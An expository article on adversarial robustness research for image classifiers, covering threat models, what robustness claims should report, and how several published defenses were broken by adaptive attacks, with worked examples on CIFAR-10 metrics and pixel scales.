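# Threat models and reporting requirements for adversarial robustness claims

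## What a robustness claim says, and where the reporting rules came from

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately made to cause a machine learning model to produce a wrong output. In an early demonstration, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*) took a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet labeled correctly with 57.7% confidence. They changed the pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The change was too small for a person to notice, but GoogLeNet labeled the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

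They found the change with a short calculation. A classifier's gradient gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the model's error. If x is the image, y its correct label and J the error, the altered image is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

with ε (epsilon), the largest change allowed to any pixel value, set here to 0.007. Each change is tiny. But an image has a great many pixels, all of them now pushing toward a wrong answer, and the pushes add up.

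A defense is any change to a model, or to the system around it, intended to make attacks fail. The defended model's clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when the attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. Nobody can try every allowed change, so researchers run attacks and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly. A better attack might find changes that theirs missed, so the count gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

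### A defense, and an attack built to beat it

A defense that Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) proposed for ImageNet photographs in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* shows how loose that bound can be. They altered every image before the classifier saw it, to try to remove whatever the attacker had added. One method kept a random selection of pixels and rebuilt the simplest image consistent with them. Another, image quilting, rebuilt the image from small patches of clean photographs. Both methods involve randomness, and neither has a gradient that an attacker can easily compute. Under the smallest limit on changes to the image that they tested, the best of these defenses kept accuracy above 60% against the strongest attack they tried.

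Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reproduced that result and then wrote an attack for this defense. Because a transformed image looks much like the original, they ran the real transformation when computing the classifier's answer but treated it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. The transformation was random, so they averaged the gradient over many draws. Each step was slightly wrong, but the errors mattered little over many steps. Accuracy fell to 0% within the same budget, and the attack could make the classifier assign every test image to a class picked in advance.

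This is an adaptive attack: one that the attacker designs after the defense is fixed, using knowledge of how it works.

Whether the attack refuted the original claim depends on which attackers the claim covered, and the paper by Guo and colleagues is unclear about this. Their experiments assumed a "gray-box" attacker, who has the model's weights but does not know that a transformation is in place. Yet one of their stated aims was a defense that still works when the attacker has information about it, and at one point they described their gray-box results as holding in the "white-box setting". They left attacks designed to circumvent the transformations to future work. Their numbers stand if the claim covers only gray-box attackers, but are wrong by sixty points if it also covers attackers who know about the defense. Athalye and colleagues took the broader reading, and added in a footnote,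 after corresponding with Guo and colleagues, that the defense may be stronger against an attacker who lacks complete information about the quilting process.

### The three parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies in advance the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities under which a defense is claimed to hold. This three-part division is older than most work on deep networks. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) used it in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* to work out an attacker's best strategy. They drew on a more general framework, online since 2017 as *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, which assumes that an adversary acts rationally toward a goal within the limits of what she knows and can manipulate. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) adopted the same three headings in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

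The attacker's goal determines what counts as a success. An untargeted attack succeeds on any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs a particular one. In malware detection, a malicious program that passes as harmless is a breach, but a harmless program flagged as malicious may not matter.

Threat models differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the model's weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see some form of output, which may be a full set of probabilities or only the top label. Researchers use "gray-box" for various levels of knowledge in between.

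An attacker's capabilities are the inputs they may submit. The permitted altered versions of an input make up its perturbation set. For images, this set is usually defined as every x′ whose distance D(x, x′) from the original x is at most ε. The distance is most often an ℓp norm, such as the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel value, or the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Other domains need different rules. For example, an attacker who disguises malware may rewrite as much of the program as they like, as long as it still does its damage.

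With these choices made, robustness becomes a definite quantity. Carlini and colleagues write one common version as an expected worst-case loss,

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε ]

where f is the model and L the penalty for its answer. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expression equals one minus the robust accuracy. Change D, ε or the definition of a wrong answer, and it is a different number.

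Three headings do not suit every system equally well. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), on models that learn to predict how an environment responds to actions, describes attackers along six dimensions. These still include knowledge, but also which part of the system the attacker can access, such as memory or logs, and whether the attack survives a memory refresh or retraining.

### From nine re-examined defenses to a shared checklist

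The guidelines came from people who broke defenses and kept finding the same mistakes. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and defeated all ten. One method caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker did not know a detector was there. It failed every time against an attacker who did know, even though the alterations were only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected model. They ended the paper with a few simple guidelines for evaluating later proposals.

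A year later, a re-examination of new defenses drew attention to the advice. Athalye and colleagues looked at defenses accepted to the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. They took the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof and attacked each under its stated threat model. They circumvented seven, six completely and one partly. All seven relied on what they named obfuscated gradients, which deny gradient-following attacks a useful direction without removing the adversarial examples.

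Both defenses that held up trained the model on adversarial examples, and the claims made for both were modest. One kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color pictures, and the other kept about 15% under a tighter limit on the attacker. Athalye and colleagues attributed the second defense's modest claim to its developers having tested it with a strong attack.

The seven-out-of-nine figure comes from the papers that made the strongest claims, so it is not a failure rate for all defense research. The selection left out two defenses with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. It also included a detection method whose authors said they had not intended it as a defense.

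In their discussion section, the three authors asked for a realistic threat model, specific and testable claims, and evaluation against adaptive attacks. Their example of a complete claim was 90% accuracy against an attacker with full white-box access whose changes are bounded by ε = 0.031 in ℓ∞ distance. The example is good, but it omits the dataset and the scale of the pixel values. The paper states elsewhere that pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 0.031 is about 8 of the 256 levels in an ordinary image. On a scale from 0 to 255, 0.031 would be a small fraction of one level, and the claim would show almost no robustness.

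The paper won a best-paper award at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning. The award came with a second talk, which was devoted entirely to advice. Athalye and colleagues summarized that advice on their slides as a precise threat model, a clear proposal of one specific defense with code and models available, and a thorough evaluation. The list of questions to answer in a threat model now began with "What dataset is considered?"

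Carlini (2018) put much of the talk on a web page, *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*. The page is mostly about how to attack, and it uses a toy cipher to explain the need for adaptive attacks. Suppose someone encrypts messages by shifting each letter 13 places, and an attacker reads them by shifting back 13. If the designer changes the shift to 14, the old attack fails, but the cipher is no safer. Carlini also argued that well over half of the more than 200 defense papers then online had defenses that could already stop a fixed set of existing attacks, so another paper that did the same added nothing.

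A notice at the top of that page now marks it as out of date and refers readers to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, dated 18 February 2019. Some of the page's paragraphs went into the paper almost word for word, but others changed. For example, the page recommended at least 1,000 steps for an iterative attack, while the paper suggests doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack does no better.

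The paper has nine authors, from Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen, and they include people who had built defenses as well as people who had broken them. Aleksander Mądry had co-written one of the two ICLR defenses that withstood attack, and Ian Goodfellow had co-written one of the six that were completely broken. They published the paper as a living document, with source files open to outside contributions and an author list "subject to change", because they expected other mistakes to replace the common ones of 2019.

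### What authors should report

Carlini and colleagues divide their checklist into common severe flaws, common pitfalls, and special cases that apply to fewer evaluations. Much of the severe flaws list consists of experiments to run, especially adaptive attacks and sanity tests of the attacks. The rest covers what authors must report in the paper or release with it.

| Item | What the authors should provide |
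|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, on the assumption that the attacker knows how the defense works, with a justification for any ℓp limit |
| Code and models | Source code and trained models, with installation instructions and a one-line script that classifies an input with the defense in place |
| Clean accuracy | Accuracy without attack and, for a defense that may refuse inputs, a curve that shows the cost of refusing more of them |
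| Accuracy against budget | A curve of attack success, or of the accuracy that remains, as the permitted change grows, extended until the attack always succeeds |
| Attacks | Every attack applied, with all its hyperparameters (settings such as the number of steps) |

The last item is less of a burden than it sounds, because Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied attacks, each carefully tuned to the defense, to a long table of nearly identical attacks not adapted to it.

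They are also unusually wary of their own list, calling its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They write that a worthless defense could probably satisfy every item, and that some of the strongest defenses then known did not. The first entry under severe flaws is an instruction not to follow the list mindlessly. This is in some tension with their warning that an evaluation which errs on any severe item probably has "fundamental and irredeemable flaws". The two are consistent if a missing item creates a strong presumption against a paper, which its authors can rebut by giving their reasons. How the list was made supports that reading. Its authors included each item because they knew of several broken evaluations in which following it would have exposed the mistake.

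Recent work shows how easily researchers can use a standard tool instead of working out which attacks to run. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the checklist, including its item on adaptive attacks, and then measures robustness with AutoAttack, a ready-made set of four attacks with fixed settings. AutoAttack is a reasonable choice for comparing the vulnerability of ordinary models, as that paper does, but it would not be enough for a new defense, because its attacks were not designed with that defense in mind.

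### Three reasons to measure robustness

What a paper has to state also depends on why its authors care about robustness. Carlini and colleagues separate three motives.

The most obvious case is a real attacker, such as a spammer trying to get past a filter or someone who wants an image detector to pass pornography as safe. Here the threat model has to describe a person who could plausibly exist, with something to gain and a realistic route to the system. A spam filter's designers may be right to assume that the spammer cannot reach the underlying model, and their evaluation will then look quite different from one for a self-driving car's vision system. The familiar attacker who doctors road signs is less plausible by this standard, and Carlini and colleagues remark that such a person may have little financial reason to do it.

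Other researchers want to know how badly a model can fail when nobody is attacking it. Random testing is a poor guide to rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of producing even one failure. A search for the worst case can find failures that random sampling misses. The "attacker" is then only a search method, so it hardly matters whether a real attacker could behave that way. The choice of perturbation set is very important, because the set has to cover the conditions the system might meet. Restricting the attacker's knowledge makes little sense here, because it can weaken the search but doesn't make those conditions any easier.

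The third motive is to compare classifiers with people. Classifiers that match or beat humans on ordinary images can do no better than guessing after changes that would not trouble a human, which suggests that the two reach their decisions differently. The checklist has no separate item for this motive, but the comparison works only if humans would judge that the permitted changes leave the right answer the same, so authors need to justify that assumption. They should probably also report how long people viewed the images, because Carlini and colleagues note that humans under time pressure seem vulnerable to some adversarial examples too.

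Robustness evaluations require adaptive attacks, whatever the motive for testing. Someone guarding a spam filter and someone comparing a network with human vision both need to know their model's greatest vulnerability, and an attack not designed for that model will tend to understate it.

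## Why a claim without a threat model cannot be tested

An adaptive attack is an attempt to disprove a robustness claim, and it can succeed only if the claim specifies which attacks count. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues want everyone who proposes a defense to state a threat model, even people who have no real attacker in mind. Without one, they write, proposals are often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". Their argument takes only a few sentences, but many disputes about whether an attack broke a defense depend on one of its steps.

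### The argument, step by step

The argument starts from the view, made famous by the philosopher Karl Popper, that a scientific claim must be refutable by some possible experiment.

The next step concerns the form of a robustness claim. Someone who calls a model robust means more than that a few attacks failed. They mean that no permitted attack succeeds. Let f be the defended model, A the set of permitted attacks, and acc(f, a) the accuracy that remains after attack a has altered the test inputs. The claim is then

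acc(f, a) ≥ r for every a in A

where r is the promised robust accuracy. To refute it, a critic needs a single attack a* that belongs to A and leaves accuracy below r. Athalye and colleagues call this an asymmetry: an attacker needs only one way through, while a defender has to show that there is none.

An attack may have to succeed on many images to refute a claim. Suppose r is 90% and the test set is the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10. The claim allows 1,000 mistakes, so one doctored picture is not enough to refute it. A model with 95% clean accuracy, which Athalye and colleagues got from an undefended network on these pictures, already makes 500 mistakes without any attack, so the attacker has to cause just over 500 more to refute the claim.

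Without a definition of A, nobody can say whether a* belongs to it. The authors can respond to every successful attack by saying they never meant to cover it, so no experiment can contradict them. Or a critic can assume that A contains everything, including replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog or flipping bits in the network's weights. The claim is then false before anyone runs a test, and refuting it teaches nobody anything about the model. A limit that is far too generous has the same effect. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each by up to 0.5, they can turn every image into the same solid gray, and no classifier can do better than guess.

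A robustness claim without a threat model can sometimes be refuted, because even a vague claim has some content. Anyone who calls an image classifier robust presumably means at least that changing each pixel by one level out of 256 will not make it fail. If an attack of that size brings accuracy to zero, the claim is false on every sensible reading. But if the attack needs a change of, say, eight levels, or knowledge of some detail that the authors thought of as private, readers can't tell whether it refutes the claim. Surviving an attack is also weak evidence for the claim, because it is unclear how much of the claim the attack tested.

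Researchers share conventions, so an informed reader can sometimes infer a threat model that a paper leaves out. Athalye and colleagues used the same ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 to test five of the six CIFAR-10 papers they examined, and such a reader could have supplied that number. Conventions help less with the attacker's knowledge, which is where the two readings of the claim by Guo and colleagues differed.

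Anyone can test the sample claim that Athalye and colleagues offered because it specifies 90% accuracy against attacks with full white-box access and changes of at most 0.031 in ℓ∞ distance. Under this claim, an attack may use the model's weights but may not repaint a corner of the picture, since that changes some pixels by far more than 0.031. If a permitted attack leaves 88% accuracy, the claim is false. If it leaves 91%, the claim stands, though another attack could still refute it. "Our model is robust" doesn't specify which attacks are permitted or what accuracy would refute it, so both are open to dispute.

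### Thermometer encoding, a precise claim that failed

One of the ICLR 2018 defenses is an example of a claim that was cleanly refuted. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman et al., 2018) replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, the value 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, and because the row changes only in jumps, an attacker can't use an ordinary gradient through it. Buckman and colleagues therefore wrote LS-PGA, an attack for encoded inputs, and trained the network on the adversarial examples it produced. They reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack rose from 50.00% to 79.16%.

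Athalye and colleagues ran LS-PGA on such a model at ε = 0.031 and got the same 80%. They then computed the gradient through a smooth approximation of the encoding, much as they had done with the image transformations of Guo and colleagues, and accuracy fell to 30% (another version of their paper gives 20%). Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%, so the encoding had made the model less robust. Their explanation is that the network had learned to resist LS-PGA, a comparatively weak attack, and so never had to adapt to a stronger one. An encoded network without adversarial training kept 1% accuracy at half the limit and none at the full limit, no measurable improvement over an ordinary network.

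Both sides agreed on the images, the size of the changes and the attacker's access to the model. Only the attack method differed, so they had no grounds to dispute whether the new attack belonged to A.

The original number holds only if "under the strongest known white-box attack" is read literally. A then contains only what LS-PGA finds, and Athalye and colleagues confirmed the claim when they reproduced the 80%. But read this way, the claim only records the result of one experiment, and nobody would adopt an encoding because it resists an attack when a better attack exists. For the claim to be of interest, A has to contain everything an attacker could submit with the stated access, whatever method they used to find it. Carlini and colleagues insist that a threat model must not constrain the attacker's approach.

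However, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020), a survey written for defenders, says that a threat model also delimits how the attacker will carry out the attack. That does no harm in a survey, which aims to sort attacks into kinds, but in a defense claim it would allow authors to exclude every method they had not thought of.

### The LID detector, which its authors did not call a defense

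Another of the nine ICLR papers is harder to judge. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, wanted to know what distinguishes the regions where adversarial examples lie. Their measure, LID for short, rests on a fact about volume. Double the radius of a ball in m dimensions and its volume grows by a factor of 2ᵐ, so the rate of growth reveals m. They count neighboring data points in place of volume and estimate

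LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σ log(rᵢ / rₖ) ]⁻¹

where rᵢ is the distance from x to its i-th nearest neighbor and the sum runs over the k nearest. They measure these distances inside the network, layer by layer. They expected adversarial examples to score high, because an attacker can push an image in many directions that natural images never take.

The scores did differ enough for a simple classifier to pick out attacked images. It ranked a random adversarial example above a random harmless one about 99% of the time against the strongest of five attacks on CIFAR-10. Ma and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack that searched for both a wrong answer and a low LID score. It failed on all 1,000 images from each of three datasets when the detector used all layers. They concluded that adding LID to the attack's objective does not make detection harder.

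That reads like a security claim, but they also wrote that their main goal was to characterize adversarial examples, that a pure defense would need stronger assumptions about the threat model, and that they were leaving robustness to variations such as attack confidence for later. They stressed to Athalye and colleagues in correspondence that they did not intend the classifier as a defense.

Athalye and colleagues attacked the LID detector anyway, because readers would naturally wonder whether it could serve as a defense. They found that the earlier adaptive attack had failed because an image's nearest neighbors change as the image is altered, so a gradient computed from the current neighbors points the wrong way. They therefore dropped the LID term, ignored the detector, and looked for images that the network misclassified with high confidence. This attack reduced accuracy to 2% within ε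 = 0.015. The detector passed 97% of the altered images as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered ones.

It is hard to say whether this refuted a claim about defense, because Ma and colleagues had not specified a limit on the attacker's changes or the accuracy the detector would maintain. They could fairly reply that they had set high-confidence attacks aside, but a reader who had taken "does not make detection more difficult" as a promise could also fairly feel misled. The claim falls on the unfalsifiable side of the dilemma, though no one acted in bad faith.

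The attack did bear on the scientific claim that high LID is a mark of adversarial examples in general. Athalye and colleagues asked whether high LID might be a by-product of certain attacks. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) took up that question in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples*. They varied the confidence of the adversarial examples, and they also found LID ineffective on examples made on a different network. They concluded that LID has limited ability to characterize adversarial examples, which is the purpose Ma and colleagues had given it. Ma and colleagues had noted that they ran their attacks at default settings, without looking for the strongest versions. The missing scope matters here too, because the evidence cast doubt only on the broad claim that "adversarial examples have high LID", and not on the narrower claim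 that "the examples that these five attacks produce at default settings have high LID".

### What an attacker has to show

Critics must judge a defense against the attacks it is claimed to cover. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defense claimed to be robust to changes of at most 1.5 in ℓ2 distance. They write that someone who fools it with changes below 0.1 in ℓ∞ distance has found something important but has not broken the defense.

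The two limits are far apart. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so changing every one of them by 0.1 produces a change of ℓ2 length 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5, more than three times the defense's limit of 1.5. To stay within that limit, an attacker who changes all the values equally can move each by only 0.027. Some ℓ∞ attacks would also fall within the ℓ2 limit and count as breaks, so the critic has to measure the ℓ2 length of the changes they make.

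The rule makes attackers work harder. Athalye and colleagues note that it is often easy to find unnoticeable changes that fool a model if one ignores the threat model. They kept to the original limits because that was the only way to show that the original evaluations were inadequate and the claims wrong. They applied the same rule to the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues, which covers ℓ∞ changes. Citing Sharma and Chen, they report that the method gives only limited robustness under other distances, but they still list it as a defense that held up because its claims did not cover those distances. It is a mistake for a reviewer to reject a paper because its defense fails against attacks it never claimed to stop.

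A critic also has to attack the system as proposed. Defense-GAN, which Athalye and colleagues broke only in part, replaces each input with the closest image that a trained generator can produce, and classifies that image. They found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which is enough to refute the idea behind the defense. But these examples did not fool the actual program, because its search for the closest image is imperfect and happened to alter them enough that they no longer fooled the classifier. Athalye and colleagues needed a different attack for the program, which reduced its accuracy to 55%. They reported that figure in their results table and the 0% accuracy for the underlying principle in a note.

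### Claims that shrink and claims that start small

Authors whose defense has failed sometimes answer that they had a weaker attacker in mind. They may be right, since a claim about A′, a smaller set of attacks inside A, can hold even if the claim about A is false. Image quilting may be such a case, as Athalye and colleagues allowed in their footnote.

The defense may still hold against a more limited attacker, but nobody can say more than that until somebody builds an attack for that particular attacker. The narrower claim is a new claim that needs its own number and its own adaptive tests, and it doesn't make the old figure correct. Carlini and colleagues write that if a defense was reported at 99% and a later attack brought it to 80%, subsequent papers should report 80%, because "the original result is wrong".

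It also matters which attackers a threat model excludes. "The attacker cannot see which patches we use" describes a kind of attacker that could have been specified before the defense was broken, and a defender can give reasons for thinking that such attackers are the main danger. "The attacker does not approximate our gradient" does not describe any realistic attacker. It excludes only the attack that worked, so the next critic needs only a small variation to break the defense again. If the defender responds to each break with another such exclusion, the claim becomes unfalsifiable again.

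Other claims are narrow from the start. The usual example is a claim about the "zero-knowledge" attacker, who does not know that there is a defense. Such a claim can be precise, testable and true, and still be nearly worthless, so a good threat model must do more than make a claim falsifiable. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying this attacker as a threat model and call success against it a bare minimum. It is only a minimum because robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same as the set A grows. A defense that fails against a weak attacker also fails against every stronger one who could use the same attack, but a defense that withstands the weak attacker may still fail against a stronger one.

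In 2017, Carlini and Wagner used zero-knowledge attacks to show that some detectors failed even the easiest test. Other researchers later cited their paper to justify testing only against such attacks. In the 2019 guidelines, Carlini and Wagner say they regret not making their purpose explicit, and they discourage citing the paper as such a justification.

A modest claim can still be informative, though, and stating it precisely lets readers see how modest it is. The two ICLR defenses that withstood attack kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031 and 15% at ε = 0.015, both on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞ distance. Every change allowed at the tighter limit is also allowed at the looser one, so a model whose robust accuracy really is 47% at 0.031 must keep at least 47% at 0.015, which makes it the stronger model at both limits. Readers could not have made this comparison if each paper had only called its classifier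 "robust".

### Defenses that name no attacker

Some researchers aim at robustness in general and would consider any particular A beside the point. They are the most awkward case for the argument, because it would be odd if a demand for precision ruled out their more ambitious project. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer urged people who study adversarial examples to broaden what they mean by robustness, and in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) the researchers they were addressing agreed that a broader notion would become increasingly important.

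Carlini and colleagues don't rule out claims of general improvement, but they suggest that anyone who makes one should try several easy tests that played no part in building the defense. For images, these include random rotations and shifts, corruptions that imitate what commonly happens to images in practice, and random noise of increasing strength. An evaluator can search rotations and shifts by brute force, so a defense cannot pass merely by hiding its gradient. They add that authors must not train on these tests. A model trained on rotated images may well handle them, but this is no longer evidence about changes that its designers did not foresee.

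This amounts to replacing one set A with a list of sets, and a promised accuracy with a comparison. The defended model should do better than the same model without the defense on each kind of change in the list. Such a claim can fail, as the argument requires. It is still looser than a claim about a single threat model, because "general" covers more than any list, and people can dispute whether an improvement is general if one result in ten is bad. Authors can leave less to dispute by publishing the list before they run the tests. If they will not name any kind of change on which failure would count against the claim, the original objection applies in full.

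### How cryptographers define security

Cryptographers have long defined security relative to an adversary, usually as a game. In a standard game for encryption, the attacker picks two messages, receives the encryption of one of them, and must say which message was encrypted. Random guessing is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is the probability of a right answer minus one half. The scheme is secure if every attacker with a stated amount of computing power has a negligible advantage.

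The parts of a cryptographic security definition correspond closely to those of a robustness claim. The rules of the security game set the attacker's goal and what the attacker may see and submit. "Every attacker" covers all methods within the stated power, including those nobody has invented yet, so a proof that a cipher is secure only against published attacks would not meet the definition.

Cryptography can promise more than adversarial robustness research can. A cipher that revealed one message in ten would be useless, whereas 90% robust accuracy at ε = 0.031 would have been nearly double the best CIFAR-10 result that held up against the attacks by Athalye and colleagues. Cryptographers can also say how an attacker's advantage shrinks as the key gets longer, so users can make a system safer by choosing a longer key. Choosing a smaller ε adds no safety because it describes a weaker attacker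 without changing the model.

Some defenses come with a mathematical proof that no attack within the limit succeeds, and Carlini and colleagues prefer such proofs to experiments where they are available. These proofs generally cover a specific set of examples, such as the pictures in a test set. They show that no change smaller than ε will fool the model on those pictures, but they don't extend to new ones.

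## The attacker's goal and the inputs the attacker may use

Whether a change smaller than ε can fool a model depends on what counts as fooling it and on how one measures the change. Researchers who don't specify both could honestly report very different scores for the same model.

### What counts as a success

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model's answer f(x′) to the altered input x′ differs from the correct answer y. A targeted attack succeeds only if f(x′) = t, where t is a wrong answer chosen in advance.

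Many attackers have goals between untargeted and targeted misclassification. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes several ways to cheat a face recognition system. People on a list of banned visitors need the system to give any answer that isn't on the list. An intruder at a door that opens for staff has to pass for any one member of staff. A thief with a stolen phone has to pass for its owner. Each of these goals has the form f(x′) ∈ T, where T is the set of wrong answers useful to the attacker. T is large for the banned visitor and contains only the owner's name for the thief.

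An attacker may also want to cause errors in only one direction. In malware detection, for example, T contains only the answer "harmless", and every attack starts from a malicious program. A detector that flags every program would be perfectly robust by this measure, so a claim of this kind means little unless the paper also reports how many harmless programs the detector flags.

An attack is harder when fewer wrong answers count as success, so the model's accuracy is higher. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) reports three accuracies for a single CIFAR-10 classifier under 20-step attacks: 53.02% when any wrong class counted as success, 70.11% when the attack targeted a random wrong class, and 73.05% when it targeted the class the model rated least likely.

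The gap can be much wider on a dataset with more classes. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) describes an ImageNet classifier that kept 47% accuracy when an untargeted attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. When the attacker had to reach a randomly chosen class, the attack succeeded on only 0.40% of images. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include many breeds of dog, so an untargeted attacker can succeed by getting one terrier mistaken for another. That mistake doesn't help an attacker whose assigned target is "container ship". An attacker free to choose the target could pick an easy one and would probably do better than 0.40%, so researchers who report a targeted attack should also say how they chose the targets.

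Papers also divide by different totals when they calculate attack success rates. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides untargeted successes by the number of images that the model classified correctly before the attack, but divides targeted successes by the number of all images. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model in the benchmark had 87.3% clean accuracy and 48.3% accuracy under attack, so it misclassified 51.7% of the attacked images. If the attack never corrected a mistake, its success rate by the untargeted formula was (87.3 − 48.3) / 87.3, or about 45%. Both figures are correct, but if one paper reports the 45% and another the 52%, the difference comes only from the denominator. Carlini and colleagues add that some papers count any x′ that the model classifies differently from x as a success, even if the model had already misclassified x.

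An attacker who only needs some wrong answer can still use targeted attacks, trying each wrong class and keeping whichever attack works. This gains nothing over a perfect untargeted attack, but it often helps in practice because many untargeted attacks lower the model's confidence in the right answer, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in a wrong one. Qin and colleagues tried both on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. Accuracy was 53.96% under a direct untargeted attack and 48.79% when they targeted every wrong class. Both numbers estimate the model's untargeted robustness, and the lower one is closer to the true value.

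Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so a defense's true accuracy can't be higher against untargeted attackers than against targeted ones. Readers can quickly check whether reported results break this rule. Gilmer and colleagues call such a result "hardness inversion", cite a published defense that reported one, and take it as a sign that the attacks were not working properly.

Critics must also keep to the attacker's goal in the stated threat model. The designers of a defense called Adversarial Logit Pairing had considered only targeted attacks. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) therefore ran a targeted attack first, which reached the chosen class 98.6% of the time and left 0.6% of the images correctly classified. They also reported a 99.9% success rate for an untargeted attack, but that result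 alone would not have refuted a claim about targeted attacks.

### The permitted changes and two ways to score them

For images, the usual perturbation set is every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is most often the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 distance. A third choice, often written ℓ0, counts how many values changed, regardless of how much each one changed. Carlini and colleagues suggest ℓ0 for data with binary features, which can't change by a small amount.

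Researchers score a model on such a set in two standard ways. One is the expected worst-case loss within the budget ε, which equals one minus the robust accuracy if every wrong answer costs 1. The other is the average minimum distance to a successful attack,

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ min D(x, x′) over all x′ in Aₓ,ᵧ ]

E is the average over pairs of an input x and its correct answer y, in practice the pairs in a test set, and Aₓ,ᵧ is the set of inputs that count as a successful attack on x. For an untargeted attacker, this set contains every x′ with f(x′) ≠ y, and for a targeted one, every x′ with f(x′) = t. The evaluator can either fix the budget and measure the worst-case loss, or fix what counts as a successful attack and measure the minimum distance, which is the size of the smallest change that achieves it.

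Let r(x) be the minimum distance for image x, with r(x) = 0 if the model misclassifies x without an attack. The model withstands every change up to ε exactly when r(x) > ε, so its robust accuracy at ε is the share of test images with r(x) > ε. Many researchers report the median of r(x) rather than the mean. The median is the budget at which half the images have failed. A few very robust images can raise the mean, and calculating it requires a distance for every image, including those on which the attack never succeeded.

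Dong and colleagues measured both accuracy at a fixed perturbation size and the median distance to misclassification for eight CIFAR-10 models, and the two sets of results are consistent. One adversarially trained model had 48.3% accuracy at 8/255 (0.031). Slightly more than half its images had failed by that distance, so its median had to be slightly smaller, and it was 0.030. A model trained by a related method, TRADES, had 56.8% accuracy and a median of 0.037.

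But the two scores can also rank models differently. Under the same attack, a defense that adds random noise had a larger median distance than one whose training came with a mathematical guarantee for changes up to 2/255 (0.018 versus 0.016), but lower accuracy at 8/255 (23.5% versus 34.3%). The choice of ε can also change the ranking. TRADES did better than standard adversarial training at ε = 0.05 and worse at 0.15, so Dong and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against ε.

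A weak attack makes minimum distances look too long, just as it makes robust accuracy look too high.

### A worked example on CIFAR-10

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, for a total of 3,072 values. An image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The most common limit for these images is an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, which lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to 8.

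Programs usually divide these whole numbers by 255 before passing them to a neural network, which gives values from 0 to 1. Many then subtract each color's average value and divide by that color's standard deviation, which is often near 0.25. The same change to an image therefore has a different numerical size at each stage.

| Scale of the pixel values | Size of a change of 8 levels |
|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 8 |
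| 0 to 1 | 0.031 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.063 |
| 0 to 1, then divided by a standard deviation of 0.25 | 0.125 |

An evaluator who sets ε to 0.031 and applies it after the last step gives the attacker a quarter of the intended budget, because the limit on the original scale is then 0.031 × 0.25, or about 2/255. The adversarially trained model above has an accuracy of 48.3% at 8/255 and 87.3% without attack. Its accuracy at 2/255 must lie between the two, so this mistake could raise its score by as much as 39 percentage points.

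Such mixtures of scales are common. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated images with values from −1 to 1, converted them to a scale from 0 to 1, and then normalized them for each classifier. They avoided ambiguity by writing the classifiers' limit as 4/255. Qin and colleagues wrote theirs the same way and explained in a footnote that it means 4 units on a scale from 0 to 255.

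The choice of norm also affects which changes the attacker may make. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 values by 8/255 each. That change has an ℓ2 length of (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74, so an ℓ2 limit of 1.5 would forbid it. But the ℓ2 limit would let the attacker turn a single value from 0 to 1, a change of length 1, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. Because each limit allows changes that the other forbids, readers can't infer a model's score under one from its score under the other.

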